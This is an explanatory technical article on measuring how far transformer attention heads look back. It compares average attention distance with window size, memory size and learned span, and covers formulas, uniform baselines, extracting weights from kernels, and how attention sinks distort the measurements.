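# Measuring how far attention layers look back, and how that compares with their memory or window size

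## What attention distance, window size and memory size mean

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. An operation called attention passes information from one token's vector to another's. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) based the whole design on this operation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

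Attention distance is the number of positions between the token that receives information and a token that supplies it. The average over many tokens roughly shows how far back a layer attends. Window size is the limit on how far back a layer may attend, and memory size is the limit on how many earlier tokens it may store. Papers use "span" for all of these, so it is easy to mistakenly compare numbers that measure different things.

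### One attention head

Suppose a model is reading the sentence "The dogs that Maria saw near the old bridge were barking", with each word treated as one token. It has processed the first ten words, up to "were", and must now predict the eleventh. A good prediction depends on "dogs", eight positions before "were", because the next word describes what the dogs were doing.

A head is a single attention operation. It multiplies the vector at "were" by a learned matrix to produce a query. It multiplies the vector at every available token, including "were", by two other learned matrices to produce a key and a value for each token. The query and keys determine how much the head draws on each token, and the value is the content that token supplies. The head scores each token by taking the dot product of the query with the token's key, which is high when the two vectors line up. Vaswani and colleagues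 divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, because they suspected that large scores would otherwise push the next step into a range where the training signal almost vanishes.

That next step is the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to one, so each is a share of the query's attention. Suppose the scaled scores are 1.8 for "dogs", 1.1 for "bridge", 0 for "were" itself, and far below zero for the other seven words. The exponentials of the first three are about 6, 3 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the rest close to zero. The head then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results, so its output at "were" is mostly the value of "dogs", with some of the value of "bridge".

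### Heads, layers and direction

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. A single head averages over everything it attends to, which blurs the result, whereas several heads can draw on different tokens at once. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each token has 144 separate sets of attention weights. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that one of these heads attends mainly to the previous token and another spreads its weight roughly evenly over all earlier tokens. Any single figure for how far the model attends is therefore an average over very different heads.

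Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, so in a standard transformer information moves between tokens only through attention. The next layer repeats the procedure on the updated vectors. By the second layer, the vector at "bridge" may already contain information about "Maria" or "old", so a head that attends to "bridge" there may pick up information from further back. Attention distance counts the positions between vectors and does not measure where a vector's content came from.

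Attention can be causal or bidirectional. Under causal attention, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The layer enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, use causal attention. Under bidirectional attention, a token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The encoder half of the original transformer used it, and BERT, a model for analysing text, uses it throughout. Distance then has to be counted the same way in either direction, and a window has to cover both sides of the token. *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2023), which introduced the SeqBoat model, gives each token w past neighbours in the causal case but w/2 past and w/2 future neighbours in the bidirectional case, so the same nominal window reaches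 half as far back when attention is bidirectional.

### Four quantities that share the name "span"

The average attention distance weights each token's distance from the query by the attention that token receives. For the query at "were", "dogs" is 8 positions away, "bridge" is 1 and "were" itself is 0, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.1 tokens. Averaging in the same way over many queries gives one number per head or per layer. Vig and Belinkov call it attention distance, and the SeqBoat paper plots a closely related figure as "average attention span". The token five positions before "were" is "saw", which gets almost no weight. An average of five can therefore describe a head that always attends five tokens back, or one that divides its attention between a near token and a far one.

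*Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) gave each head a learned span, a trainable cut-off distance beyond which its weights fade to zero. The training objective included a penalty on long spans, so a long span survives only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. If the head in the example learned a span of 9 tokens, "dogs" would stay within range. If it learned a span of 6, with no gradual fade, "dogs" would get zero weight however high its score. The paper's small 12-layer model, which processed text one character at a time, learned spans that averaged 314 characters, or about fifty English words, under a permitted maximum of 8,192. This is an average of upper limits, not an average attention distance. A head with a span of 314 could still put nearly all its weight on the character just before.

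The designer chooses the permitted window or memory before training, and it applies whatever the text contains. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) uses a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer and calls it a "fixed attention span". If the example head has a window of the four preceding tokens, "were" can attend to "near", "the", "old", "bridge" and itself, but no longer to "dogs". Since the remaining weights must still sum to one, "bridge" rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and "were" from 0.1 to 0.25. The average attention distance falls from 5.1 to 0.75, even though the head's query and keys are unchanged. A short distance measured under a window is therefore weak evidence that the head would have attended nearby without one.

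The fourth quantity, nominal reach, is how far back information could travel through the whole stack of layers. Suppose the window is still four and there are two layers. In the first layer, "near" can attend to "dogs", four positions back. In the second, "were" can attend to "near", also four back, whose vector may now contain information about "dogs". The two layers therefore have a nominal reach of eight tokens, the distance from "were" back to "dogs". Jiang and colleagues multiply their 4,096-token window by 32 layers to get a "theoretical attention span" of about 131,000 tokens, though they also use "attention span" for the window itself. Effective reach is a separate quantity that depends on how much information survives so many steps.

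The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access, meaning which stored items a query can use, from readout, meaning how the query weighs those items. Window size, memory size and learned span concern access. Average attention distance describes readout, and it can change from one sentence to the next while the access rules stay the same.

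### Three ways to limit a layer's past

In a sliding window, each token can attend to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, and the window moves forward with the token. Chunking divides the sequence into blocks that do not overlap, and each token can attend only within its own block. A memory of selected tokens keeps some earlier tokens and drops others, so the tokens it keeps are not necessarily adjacent.

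Chunking gives some tokens less context than others. If the example is cut into blocks of four, the third block begins at "bridge". "Were" can then attend to "bridge" and to itself, but "bridge" cannot attend to any earlier words, whereas a sliding window of the same size would have given it four. Adding more layers with the same boundaries does not help, so another component has to carry information across them. In MEGA-chunk, a model that the SeqBoat paper uses for comparison, that component is recurrent.

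The size of a sliding window limits attention distance, so a layer that can attend only to the last four tokens can never have an average attention distance above four. When a memory holds selected tokens instead, its size alone sets no upper bound on attention distance. Suppose the layer has room for three earlier tokens and keeps "dogs", "saw" and "bridge". Its memory size is 3, yet it can attend 8 positions back. *Not All Memories are Created Equal* (Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues, 2021) defines memory size this way, as the number of stored states that a query can access. Its method, Expire-Span, selects states by computing how long to keep each one, so an important token can outlast thousands of unimportant ones. SeqBoat also selects tokens, using a small learned component to decide which ones enter attention, and its memory holds the most recent of those.

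### Why compare distance with size

Researchers were studying how far back attention looks before transformers became dominant. In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) added attention to a recurrent network, an older design that carries the past forward in one running state. They found that the attention mainly used the five most recent outputs, and that enlarging the window from 1 position to 15 barely improved the best model's predictions. Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, summarised the result as rarely attending beyond seven preceding words. These findings are weak evidence about current models, some of which can retrieve a fact from tens of thousands of tokens back.

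The practical reason today is storage. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so as not to recompute them at every step. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × stored heads per layer × entries per head × bytes per entry

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, 8 stored heads and 128 entries per head. At two bytes per entry that makes 128 KiB for each token. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, checked the formula on a graphics card and found that the cached data had exactly the predicted size. The same formula gives 512 KiB for the original LLaMA 7B, which stores four times as many heads, and 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens on their 16 GB card.

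A window stops this growth. Mistral's cache levels off at about 512 MiB after 4,096 tokens, and at 32,000 tokens it is an eighth the size of a full cache. Dropping the older keys and values loses no further information, because the window already excludes them. Newer models use much smaller windows in some layers. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, gave 27 of its model's 32 layers a window of 128 tokens and used full attention in the other five. At a context of 256,000 tokens, the cache takes 5.0 GiB, compared with 32.0 GiB if every layer used full attention.

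Savings on that scale make it worth knowing which layers and heads already attend only to nearby tokens. Many seem to, since *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements as showing that only a few heads in softmax transformers attend far back. A head whose attention rarely goes beyond 100 tokens looks like a good candidate for a 128-token window. *BOSCH* (2026), a study of which heads can do with a short window, describes another possible guide besides average distance, a score that adds up the share of a head's attention falling inside the proposed window. For the query at "were", a window of four holds 40% of the attention and leaves out the word that matters most.

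A layer may rarely use distant tokens, but losing access to them may still cause serious errors when they matter. Kannekanti and colleagues tested Mistral 7B by hiding a five-digit number in filler text and asking for it at the end. The model answered correctly in all 72 trials where the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. They then switched the window off without changing the weights. In 8,000-token prompts, the model found the number at every position they tried, so the window had caused the failures. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, beyond the context length the developers list for the model, the version without a window failed every trial, even when the number was close to the end. The windowed version still found numbers inside its window.

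## Computing the average attention distance

Measuring the average attention distance needs no training and no labelled data. A researcher runs a finished model over some text, collects the attention weights and does arithmetic on them, in this order:

1. Choose the sequences. Their length sets the greatest distance that can occur.
2. Run the model over each sequence and obtain every head's weights, as a table with one row per query and one column per key.
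3. Multiply each weight by the distance between its query and its key.
4. Add the products in each row. The weights in a row sum to one, so the total is that query's average distance.
5. Average the row totals over the queries, which gives one number per head and sequence. Then average over sequences and, if one figure per layer is enough, over heads.

Suppose a causal head processes four tokens and produces these weights:

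| Query | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average distance | Average distance under equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The last row's average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.1. The four row averages add up to 3.3, so the head's average attention distance is 3.3 ÷ 4 = 0.825 tokens. Equal weights on every permitted token would give 0.75, so the head attends slightly further back than one that ignores content. The whole excess comes from the fourth query.

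### Two formulas

Manakul and Gales (2021), in *Long-Span Summarization via Local Attention and Content Selection*, wrote this procedure as a formula for one head and one sequence of N tokens:

D = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × |i − j|

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that the query at position i gives to the key at position j. The formula uses the absolute value because it was applied to the encoder of BART, a summarization model, and that encoder attends in both directions.

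Vig and Belinkov used a single ratio for a whole collection of sentences:

D = Σ αᵢⱼ × (i − j) ÷ Σ αᵢⱼ

Both sums run over every sentence, query and key. GPT-2 is causal, so i − j is never negative. For one sequence whose rows each sum to one, the denominator is N, so the two formulas agree. Both give 0.825 for the four-token head.

Averaging D across sequences and computing one pooled ratio can give different results when the sequences differ in length. For a 10-token sequence with an average distance of 2 and a 90-token sequence with an average distance of 20, averaging the two values of D gives 11. The pooled ratio gives (10 × 2 + 90 × 20) ÷ 100 = 18.2, because it counts every query equally and the longer sequence has nine times as many. The pooled ratio is better for describing typical tokens, and the per-sequence average is better for describing typical documents.

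They also give different results when the researcher discards some of the attention. Vig and Belinkov left out all attention to the first token of each sentence, 57% of the total on average, because heads seemed to attend to that token when nothing else was relevant (an attention sink). The remaining weights in each row then no longer sum to one. In the four-token example, removing the first column leaves products that add up to 0.6 and weights that add up to 1.7, so the pooled ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.35. Dividing 0.6 by N as before gives 0.15, which is too low because it treats the discarded attention as if it had gone to distance zero. A third option is to rescale the three rows that still have any weight so that each sums to one, then average their distances, which gives 0.375.

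Rescaling weights every query equally, even one with only 1% of its attention left, while the pooled ratio weights each query by the attention it has left. Vig and Belinkov had this problem with a related statistic, entropy, which measures how widely a query spreads its attention. They did rescale for entropy, but first dropped any token that put more than 90% of its attention on the first token, so that the small remainders would not have too much influence.

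### What equal weights would give

An average attention distance of 300 tokens is hard to interpret without knowing the distance for a head that spreads its attention evenly. This uniform reference depends on which tokens a query may attend to.

For bidirectional attention, a distance of d separates N − d pairs of tokens, and each pair counts twice because either token can be the query. Adding 2 × d × (N − d) over all distances gives N(N² − 1) ÷ 3. Dividing by the N² combinations of query and key leaves (N² − 1) ÷ 3N, the formula that Manakul and Gales give. For causal attention, the query at position i can attend to distances 0 up to i − 1, which average (i − 1) ÷ 2. Averaging that over all N queries gives (N − 1) ÷ 4. The other references follow in the same way:

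| What each query may attend to | Uniform reference | Value at size 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All N tokens, in both directions | (N² − 1) ÷ 3N | 341 |
| Itself and all earlier tokens | (N − 1) ÷ 4 | 256 |
| The same, counting only queries in the second half | (3N − 2) ÷ 8 | 384 |
| A causal window of W tokens, including itself | (W − 1) ÷ 2 | 512 |
| A window with W/2 tokens on each side | about W ÷ 4 | 256 |

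An average distance of 300 in a 1,024-token sequence is thus below the reference for a bidirectional layer and above it for a causal one. Dividing the measured distance by the reference shows this and allows a rough comparison between sequences of different lengths. Vig and Belinkov's sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, and a causal head with equal weights would have an average distance of less than 7 on a sentence of that length. On the 16,384-token stretches of text used in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, its average distance would be about 4,096.

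The window formulas assume that every query has a full window, which is nearly true when the sequence is much longer than the window. With chunked attention, each chunk behaves like a short causal sequence, so the reference for chunks of C tokens is (C − 1) ÷ 4, half that of a sliding window of the same size. *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* uses half the window size as the reference in its plots for a text task and an image task. That is right for the causal text task. If the image model divides its window between past and future, as the paper prescribes for bidirectional tasks, the reference should be about a quarter of the window size.

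Software can also count a window differently from a paper. In the FlashAttention package, according to PyPI's *flash attn* page, a query at position i can attend to positions from i minus the left setting through i plus the right setting. Under causal attention, a left setting of 1,024 permits 1,025 tokens, including the query's own, so the reference is exactly 512. The extra token makes a trivial difference here but would matter for a window of four.

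Manakul and Gales also ran BART with random weights, and its average distance was slightly below 341 because some inputs were shorter than 1,024 tokens. Anyone writing code to measure attention distance can repeat this test. An average far from the reference suggests a mistake in the masking or the averaging.

### Weighted and unweighted distance

Softmax gives every permitted token some weight, so an unweighted average of the distances to all tokens with nonzero weight depends only on the mask and is the same for every head. This average may also differ from the reference above. In the four-token example, the ten permitted query-key pairs have an average distance of 1, compared with 0.75 when each query counts equally, because later queries have more keys and so contribute more pairs.

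Unweighted distances are informative when the layer picks out particular tokens. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, each query reads from one earlier position whose key matches it exactly, so the distance is the gap between the two positions and needs no weighting. A query may also find no match, so the paper records the share of queries that find one as well as the distances. In its largest model, with 834 million parameters, 56 of the 576 heads never found a match on the test text. These heads have no average distance, and entering them as zero would make their layers look more local than they are.

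Papers do not always make clear whether they weighted the average by attention. *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* describes averaging the distance from each query to its keys and then averaging over the sequence, but does not say whether the distances are weighted. For a layer that holds only selected tokens, the unweighted average shows how far apart those tokens lie, while the weighted average reflects which of them the query attends to. The paper's image models replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and squares the rest. The resulting weights need not sum to one, so a weighted average has to divide by their total.

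### Mean, median or a share of the weight

The mean is sensitive to small amounts of attention at great distances. These three invented heads, measured far into a long text, have the same mean:

| How the head attends | Mean | Median | Distance that holds 90% of the weight | Share within the last 256 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every query puts 99% on the previous token and 1% on a token 10,000 back | 101 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
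| 99 queries in 100 attend only to the previous token, and one attends only to a token 10,000 back | 101 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Every query spreads its weight evenly over itself and the 202 tokens before it | 101 | 101 | 182 | 100% |

Only the evenly spread head puts any attention near distance 101. The median and the 90% distance separate it from the other two heads, but they make both of those look purely local and don't distinguish between them. A 256-token window would remove 1% of the first head's weight at every query, which may hardly matter. It would remove all of the second head's weight at one query in a hundred, and that query might be the one used to look up a name. Finding a head like the second requires keeping the average distance for each query and checking the largest values before averaging across queries.

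The mean also obscures rarer cases. If a head attends to the previous token except at one query in 10,000, where it attends 8,000 tokens back, its mean distance is 1.8 tokens. A window of 16 tokens would seem more than large enough based on that mean alone.

A histogram avoids the need to choose one statistic in advance. *BOSCH* adds up each head's attention at every distance over a set of texts and divides by the total to get the share of attention that went 0 tokens back, 1 token back and so on. The mean, the median, the 90% distance and the share inside any window can all be computed from the histogram. It needs only one number per distance, not one per query-key pair like the full table of attention weights. But it pools the queries, so the first two heads in the table above have identical histograms.

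With coarser bins, the result depends on whether one adds up or averages the weights in each bin. *ACC* (2026), a study of training models on long contexts, averages each head's weights within each range of distances and compares the model before and after training. Averages work for this comparison because the bins are the same both times, but they do not show how a head divides its attention between near and distant tokens. The average per token pair can look negligible at long range even when the total is large. If a query gives a weight of 0.0001 to each of 1,000 distant tokens, those tokens together receive a tenth of its attention.

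Some statistics that look similar do not measure distance. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts how many keys it takes to cover 75% of the last token's attention in Llama-3-8B. In the earlier example, where "were" gave 0.6 to "dogs" and 0.3 to "bridge", that number is two, and it would still be two if "dogs" were 8,000 tokens away. A small count suggests that a small memory of selected tokens might be enough, but it does not support using a small window.

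### Heads and layers

Unlike the median and the 90% distance, the mean is a weighted sum, so averaging the heads' weight tables and then computing one distance gives the same answer as computing a distance for each head and averaging those. The number of heads in a layer therefore does not by itself change the layer's average distance. Aggarwal (2026) relied on this in *Prism Transformer* to compare a standard model with one that has fewer, wider heads in its early layers.

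A layer's average attention distance may not match that of any of its heads. If eleven heads attend one token back and the twelfth attends 1,000 back, the layer's mean is about 84. Averaging the heads' attention weights and then taking the median gives 1, while averaging the twelve heads' medians gives about 84, so the order of the steps matters for medians. Any decision about individual heads, such as which ones to give a short window, requires per-head figures.

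According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* page, the layer averages the attention weights over heads by default, which discards the separate table for each head. The averaged table is enough to compute a layer's mean distance. A researcher who wants medians or a histogram per head has to set `average_attn_weights=False` before the run, because the separate tables cannot be recovered from their average.

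### Which queries to count

Under causal attention, a token near the start of a sequence can only attend to nearby tokens. Aggarwal therefore counted only the second half of each 1,024-token sequence, where every query has at least 512 tokens of context. This raises the uniform reference from 256 to 384, so the resulting averages are not comparable with averages over all queries. In the four-token example, counting only tokens 3 and 4 raises the measured average from 0.825 to 1.4 and the reference from 0.75 to 1.25. The head goes from 10% to 12% above the reference, a much smaller change than the rise in the measured average.

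Giving every query a long preceding context has the same purpose. For its text measurement, *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* used a sequence of 8,192 tokens and gave each token at least 7,000 tokens of context.

Other studies choose queries according to what the model is doing. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) averages only over the tokens of the model's response, not the prompt. This measures how far back a head attends while the model is generating text, which may differ from how far back it attends while the model is processing the prompt. The paper then ranks the heads by this average and labels, for example, the lowest 30% as local and the highest 30% as global. These labels are relative, so some heads would be labeled local even in a model whose heads all attend far back.

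*BOSCH* narrows the choice further in one of its comparison methods, which uses prompts with a fact hidden in long filler text. The method measures how far each head's strongest attention lies from the last token of the answer. This makes a head that fetches the hidden fact stand out, which it might not do in an average over every token of ordinary text. However, the result depends on one artificial task.

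### Getting the weights out of a model

The formulas require the attention weights, which current software usually doesn't make available. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 weight tables per sequence. At 8,192 tokens, each table has about 67 million entries, so at two bytes per entry the tables together take up about 137 GB, more than most graphics cards can hold. Doubling the sequence length quadruples the memory required.

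Fast attention kernels, the programs that carry out attention on a graphics card, save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights. FlashAttention, the best known, takes a block of queries and works through the keys one block at a time. For each query, it keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential. It discards each block's scores before moving to the next. At the end, it divides the running sum by the running total, which gives the same output as ordinary attention.

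*Attention backends*, in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, describes the options as different ways to do the same computation, of which only the basic one, `eager`, builds the full table of attention weights. The usual way to get them is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and run it with `output_attentions=True`. This is sufficient for short sequences.

For longer inputs, processing one layer at a time helps. A single layer's tables in the example take up 4.3 GB, and the program can reduce them to distances and delete them before the next layer starts. Transformers allows this because users can register their own attention function, which doesn't have to return the weights. Hugging Face warns that users must also register a matching mask function. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and tokens may be able to attend to later tokens, padding or anything outside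 their window without any error appearing. The distances would still look plausible, but they wouldn't describe the model as it normally runs.

Two quick checks catch most errors of this sort. Each row of attention weights should sum to one, and in a causal model every weight on a later token should be zero. The second check is necessary because rows computed without the mask still sum to one.

#### Accumulating distances block by block

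At greater lengths, even one layer's tables become too big. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) estimate that the tables for a layer of 32 heads take up tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They wanted summary statistics of attention to detect answers that a source text does not support, and they showed how to collect them inside the fast kernel. For each query, the kernel can multiply each key's attention weight by any fixed function of the query's position, the key's position and the score, then sum the results over all keys. Distance depends only on the two positions, so the kernel can compute the average distance this way.

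Suppose the exponentials of the scores in the example's fourth row are 6, 1, 1 and 2, and the kernel handles two keys at a time. After the first block, the total of the exponentials is 7, and the total of exponential times distance is 6 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 20. The second block adds 3 to the first total and 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 to the second. The average distance is then 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1, as before. Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and rescale both totals when a larger score appears, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

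The share of attention within a given distance is a sum of the same kind, with a function that equals 1 within that distance and 0 beyond it. A kernel can therefore fill a histogram with a few dozen bins as it runs, and the bins give an approximate median. Statistics that need the finished weights take more computation. For example, counting the weights above 0.01 requires a second pass over the scores, because the kernel cannot compute any final weight until it has processed the query's last key.

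On an Nvidia H100 graphics card, collecting the statistics for five published detectors added 16% to the running time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Volodichev and colleagues collected them only for response tokens, so measuring every query would take longer. In one case with 785 response tokens out of 7,200, storing the weights took an extra 2.1 GiB and 501 milliseconds, compared with 23 MiB and 53 milliseconds for their method. Their method's errors were also 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, because its kernel added up 32-bit numbers, while the stored weights had already been rounded to 16 bits.

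#### Shortcuts for causal attention

FlexAttention, a PyTorch function for user-defined attention patterns, lets a researcher compute a causal head's average attention distance without writing a custom kernel. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) page describes the function as returning the attention output and a few auxiliary numbers, but not the attention weights. The values can have a different width from the keys, so a researcher can replace the values with the token positions. The output is then the average position each query attends to. For the fourth token, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, so the average distance is 4 − 1.9 = 2.1.

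This method fails for bidirectional attention, where a head that divides its weight equally between ten tokens back and ten tokens ahead would score zero. It also needs 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format that most models use can represent only every 32nd whole number between 4,096 and 8,192, so the rounding error could exceed the distance being measured. Hugging Face notes that FlashAttention does not support 32-bit input, so that kernel can't be used here.

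Another method uses the total attention that each key receives from all queries. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) computes these totals in blocks, first finishing each query's sum of exponentials and then adding up the weights per key. In a causal model, the sum of all attention-weighted distances equals the sum of the query positions minus the sum of each key's position times the attention it receives. The four tokens in the example receive 2.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the distances sum to 10 − (2.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) = 3.3, and dividing by four gives 0.825 again. This method gives only the mean over the whole sequence, not the mean for each query.

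Sampling queries is a simple way to estimate a head's average attention distance. A query's weights depend only on its own vector and the keys, so a researcher can compute complete rows of attention weights for just 64 randomly chosen queries. For all 1,024 heads at 8,192 tokens, those rows take up about 1.1 GB. The resulting mean is a fair estimate for a head that behaves similarly at most queries. But if a head attends far back at only one query in 10,000, a sample of 64 has less than a 1% chance of including such a query.

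## Attention sinks and other distortions

The first token is the most distant one that a causal head can attend to, so weight on it can dominate the average attention distance. Suppose a query puts 60% of its attention on the first token, 4,000 positions back, and the rest on tokens about 10 positions back. Its average distance is about 0.6 × 4,000 + 0.4 × 10 = 2,404 tokens, compared with about 10 if the first token is excluded.

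Language models routinely put a large share of their attention on the first token, even though that token usually adds almost nothing to the output. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention when they found it in GPT-2 small. The usual name today is attention sink, which comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023).

Sinks can also make an inactive head look like an ordinary one. If every query puts half its attention on the first token and half on itself, the head's average distance is (N − 1) ÷ 4. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, the uniform reference for causal attention, has the same average.

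### Why models attend to the first token

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to give weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. Xiao and colleagues argue that models learn to put this surplus weight on the first few tokens because every later query can attend to them.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports a test of whether the content of the first tokens matters. Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book while storing only 1,024 tokens at a time. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5,158 when the model kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with newlines raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

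*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested the softmax explanation by training small models with different attention formulas. A head counted as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. With softmax, 18% of heads had a sink. With a sigmoid function, which weighs each token separately so that the weights need not sum to one, only 0.4% did. Forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised the share of heads with sinks to 30%. All three models predicted text about equally well.

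Another of their experiments supports the idea that attending to a sink has to add little to the output. They gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so that attending to it added nothing. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token did in none. When they made the fixed value large, the extra key was a sink in only 2% of heads and the first token was in 26%. They also found that in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model, the first token's key lines up well with queries and its value is much smaller than other tokens' values.

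Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, suggest that heads are so often inactive because this limits how much information attention layers mix between tokens. Too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt lacked its usual start marker, a special token that often serves as the sink. One head in the model's first layer attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, which means it is switched off.

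Sinks can also form at tokens other than the first. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found signs of a second sink at the first newline in Mistral-7B. Sink tokens tend to have very long vectors. At layer 2, the start marker's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long. Later newlines had vectors of ordinary length.

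### How much attention goes to sinks

The amounts are large enough to change most conclusions about distance. The table includes measurements by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, from a model with ordinary softmax attention:

| Source and model | What counts as a sink | Average share of attention | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vig and Belinkov, GPT-2 small | First token of the sentence | 57% | Over 97% in some heads |
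| Qiu and colleagues, model without gates | First token | 46.7% | 83% at layer 21 |
| Oskin, Mistral-7B | Start marker, first 64 positions, newlines, and any key with over 5% of the attention | 59.8% | 84% at layer 2, 35–39% at layers 0 and 13 |

The Mistral figure uses a much broader definition than the other two, so the table does not show that Mistral has stronger sinks than GPT-2.

Differences in sink attention between layers can create a false trend with depth. Oskin used windows of 2,048 tokens, in which the first token is on average 1,023.5 positions from the query. If all the sink attention went to the first token, it would add about 860 tokens to the average distance at layer 2 and about 380 at layer 0. The layers would then appear to differ by 480 tokens even if they attended to the rest of the text in the same way.

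Attention sinks also distort comparisons between models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the start marker more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained small models on different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token contexts and much more common in those trained on longer ones. A larger model, or one trained on longer contexts, may therefore have a greater average attention distance simply because more of its attention goes to the first token.

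Windowed layers lose the sink once the window has moved past the start of the text. Gu and colleagues found that the oldest token still inside the window does not usually take over as a sink. In a model that mixes full and windowed layers, part of the difference in raw attention distance between the two kinds therefore comes from the sink. OpenAI's open *gpt-oss* models alternate the two kinds of layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the sink in the 20B *gpt-oss* model grows and shrinks from one layer to the next, and suggests that the alternating layer types are the reason.

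Some systems deliberately keep the first tokens available. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited existing models to 64 tokens, always including the first four in the text. The models kept 99% of their average score on six benchmarks but failed almost completely at math word problems that required a written solution. Such a layer has a memory size of 64, but a query at position 10,001 that puts 60% of its attention on the first token has an average distance of at least 6,000. The span can therefore exceed the memory size even when the layer retrieves no distant content.

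### Learned sinks and gates

Some newer models give heads other ways to produce little output, which changes how much attention the first token gets. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number s that adds a term to the softmax denominator:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ (exp(s) + sum of exp(score) over all available tokens)

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the learned sink as a learnable version of an earlier proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator. The extra term takes a share of the attention, which the model then discards. The model does not rescale the other weights, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one (*Heads of Security*, 2026). The learned sink is also available in windowed layers, wherever the window is.

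Including exp(s) in the softmax denominator lowers the computed average distance. For the fourth query in the four-token example, the exponentials were 6, 1, 1 and 2. If exp(s) is 10, the weights become 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. The weighted distances now add up to 1.05 instead of 2.1, although the head divides its attention among the real tokens in the same proportions as before. Dividing 1.05 by the sum of the weights, 0.5, gives 2.1 again.

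A learned sink does not always replace the one at the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing one in a 10-billion-parameter model. The learned sink took most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Predictions did not consistently improve, and the developers left the learned sink out of their final design. The gpt-oss models still have first-token sinks too, particularly in their middle layers.

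Gates have had a larger effect. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by numbers between zero and one, computed from the query token. A gate near zero suppresses the output directly, so the head can produce little output without attending to a sink. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and at layer 21 from 83% to 4%. The raw average attention distance would also fall sharply, even if the heads retrieved the same content.

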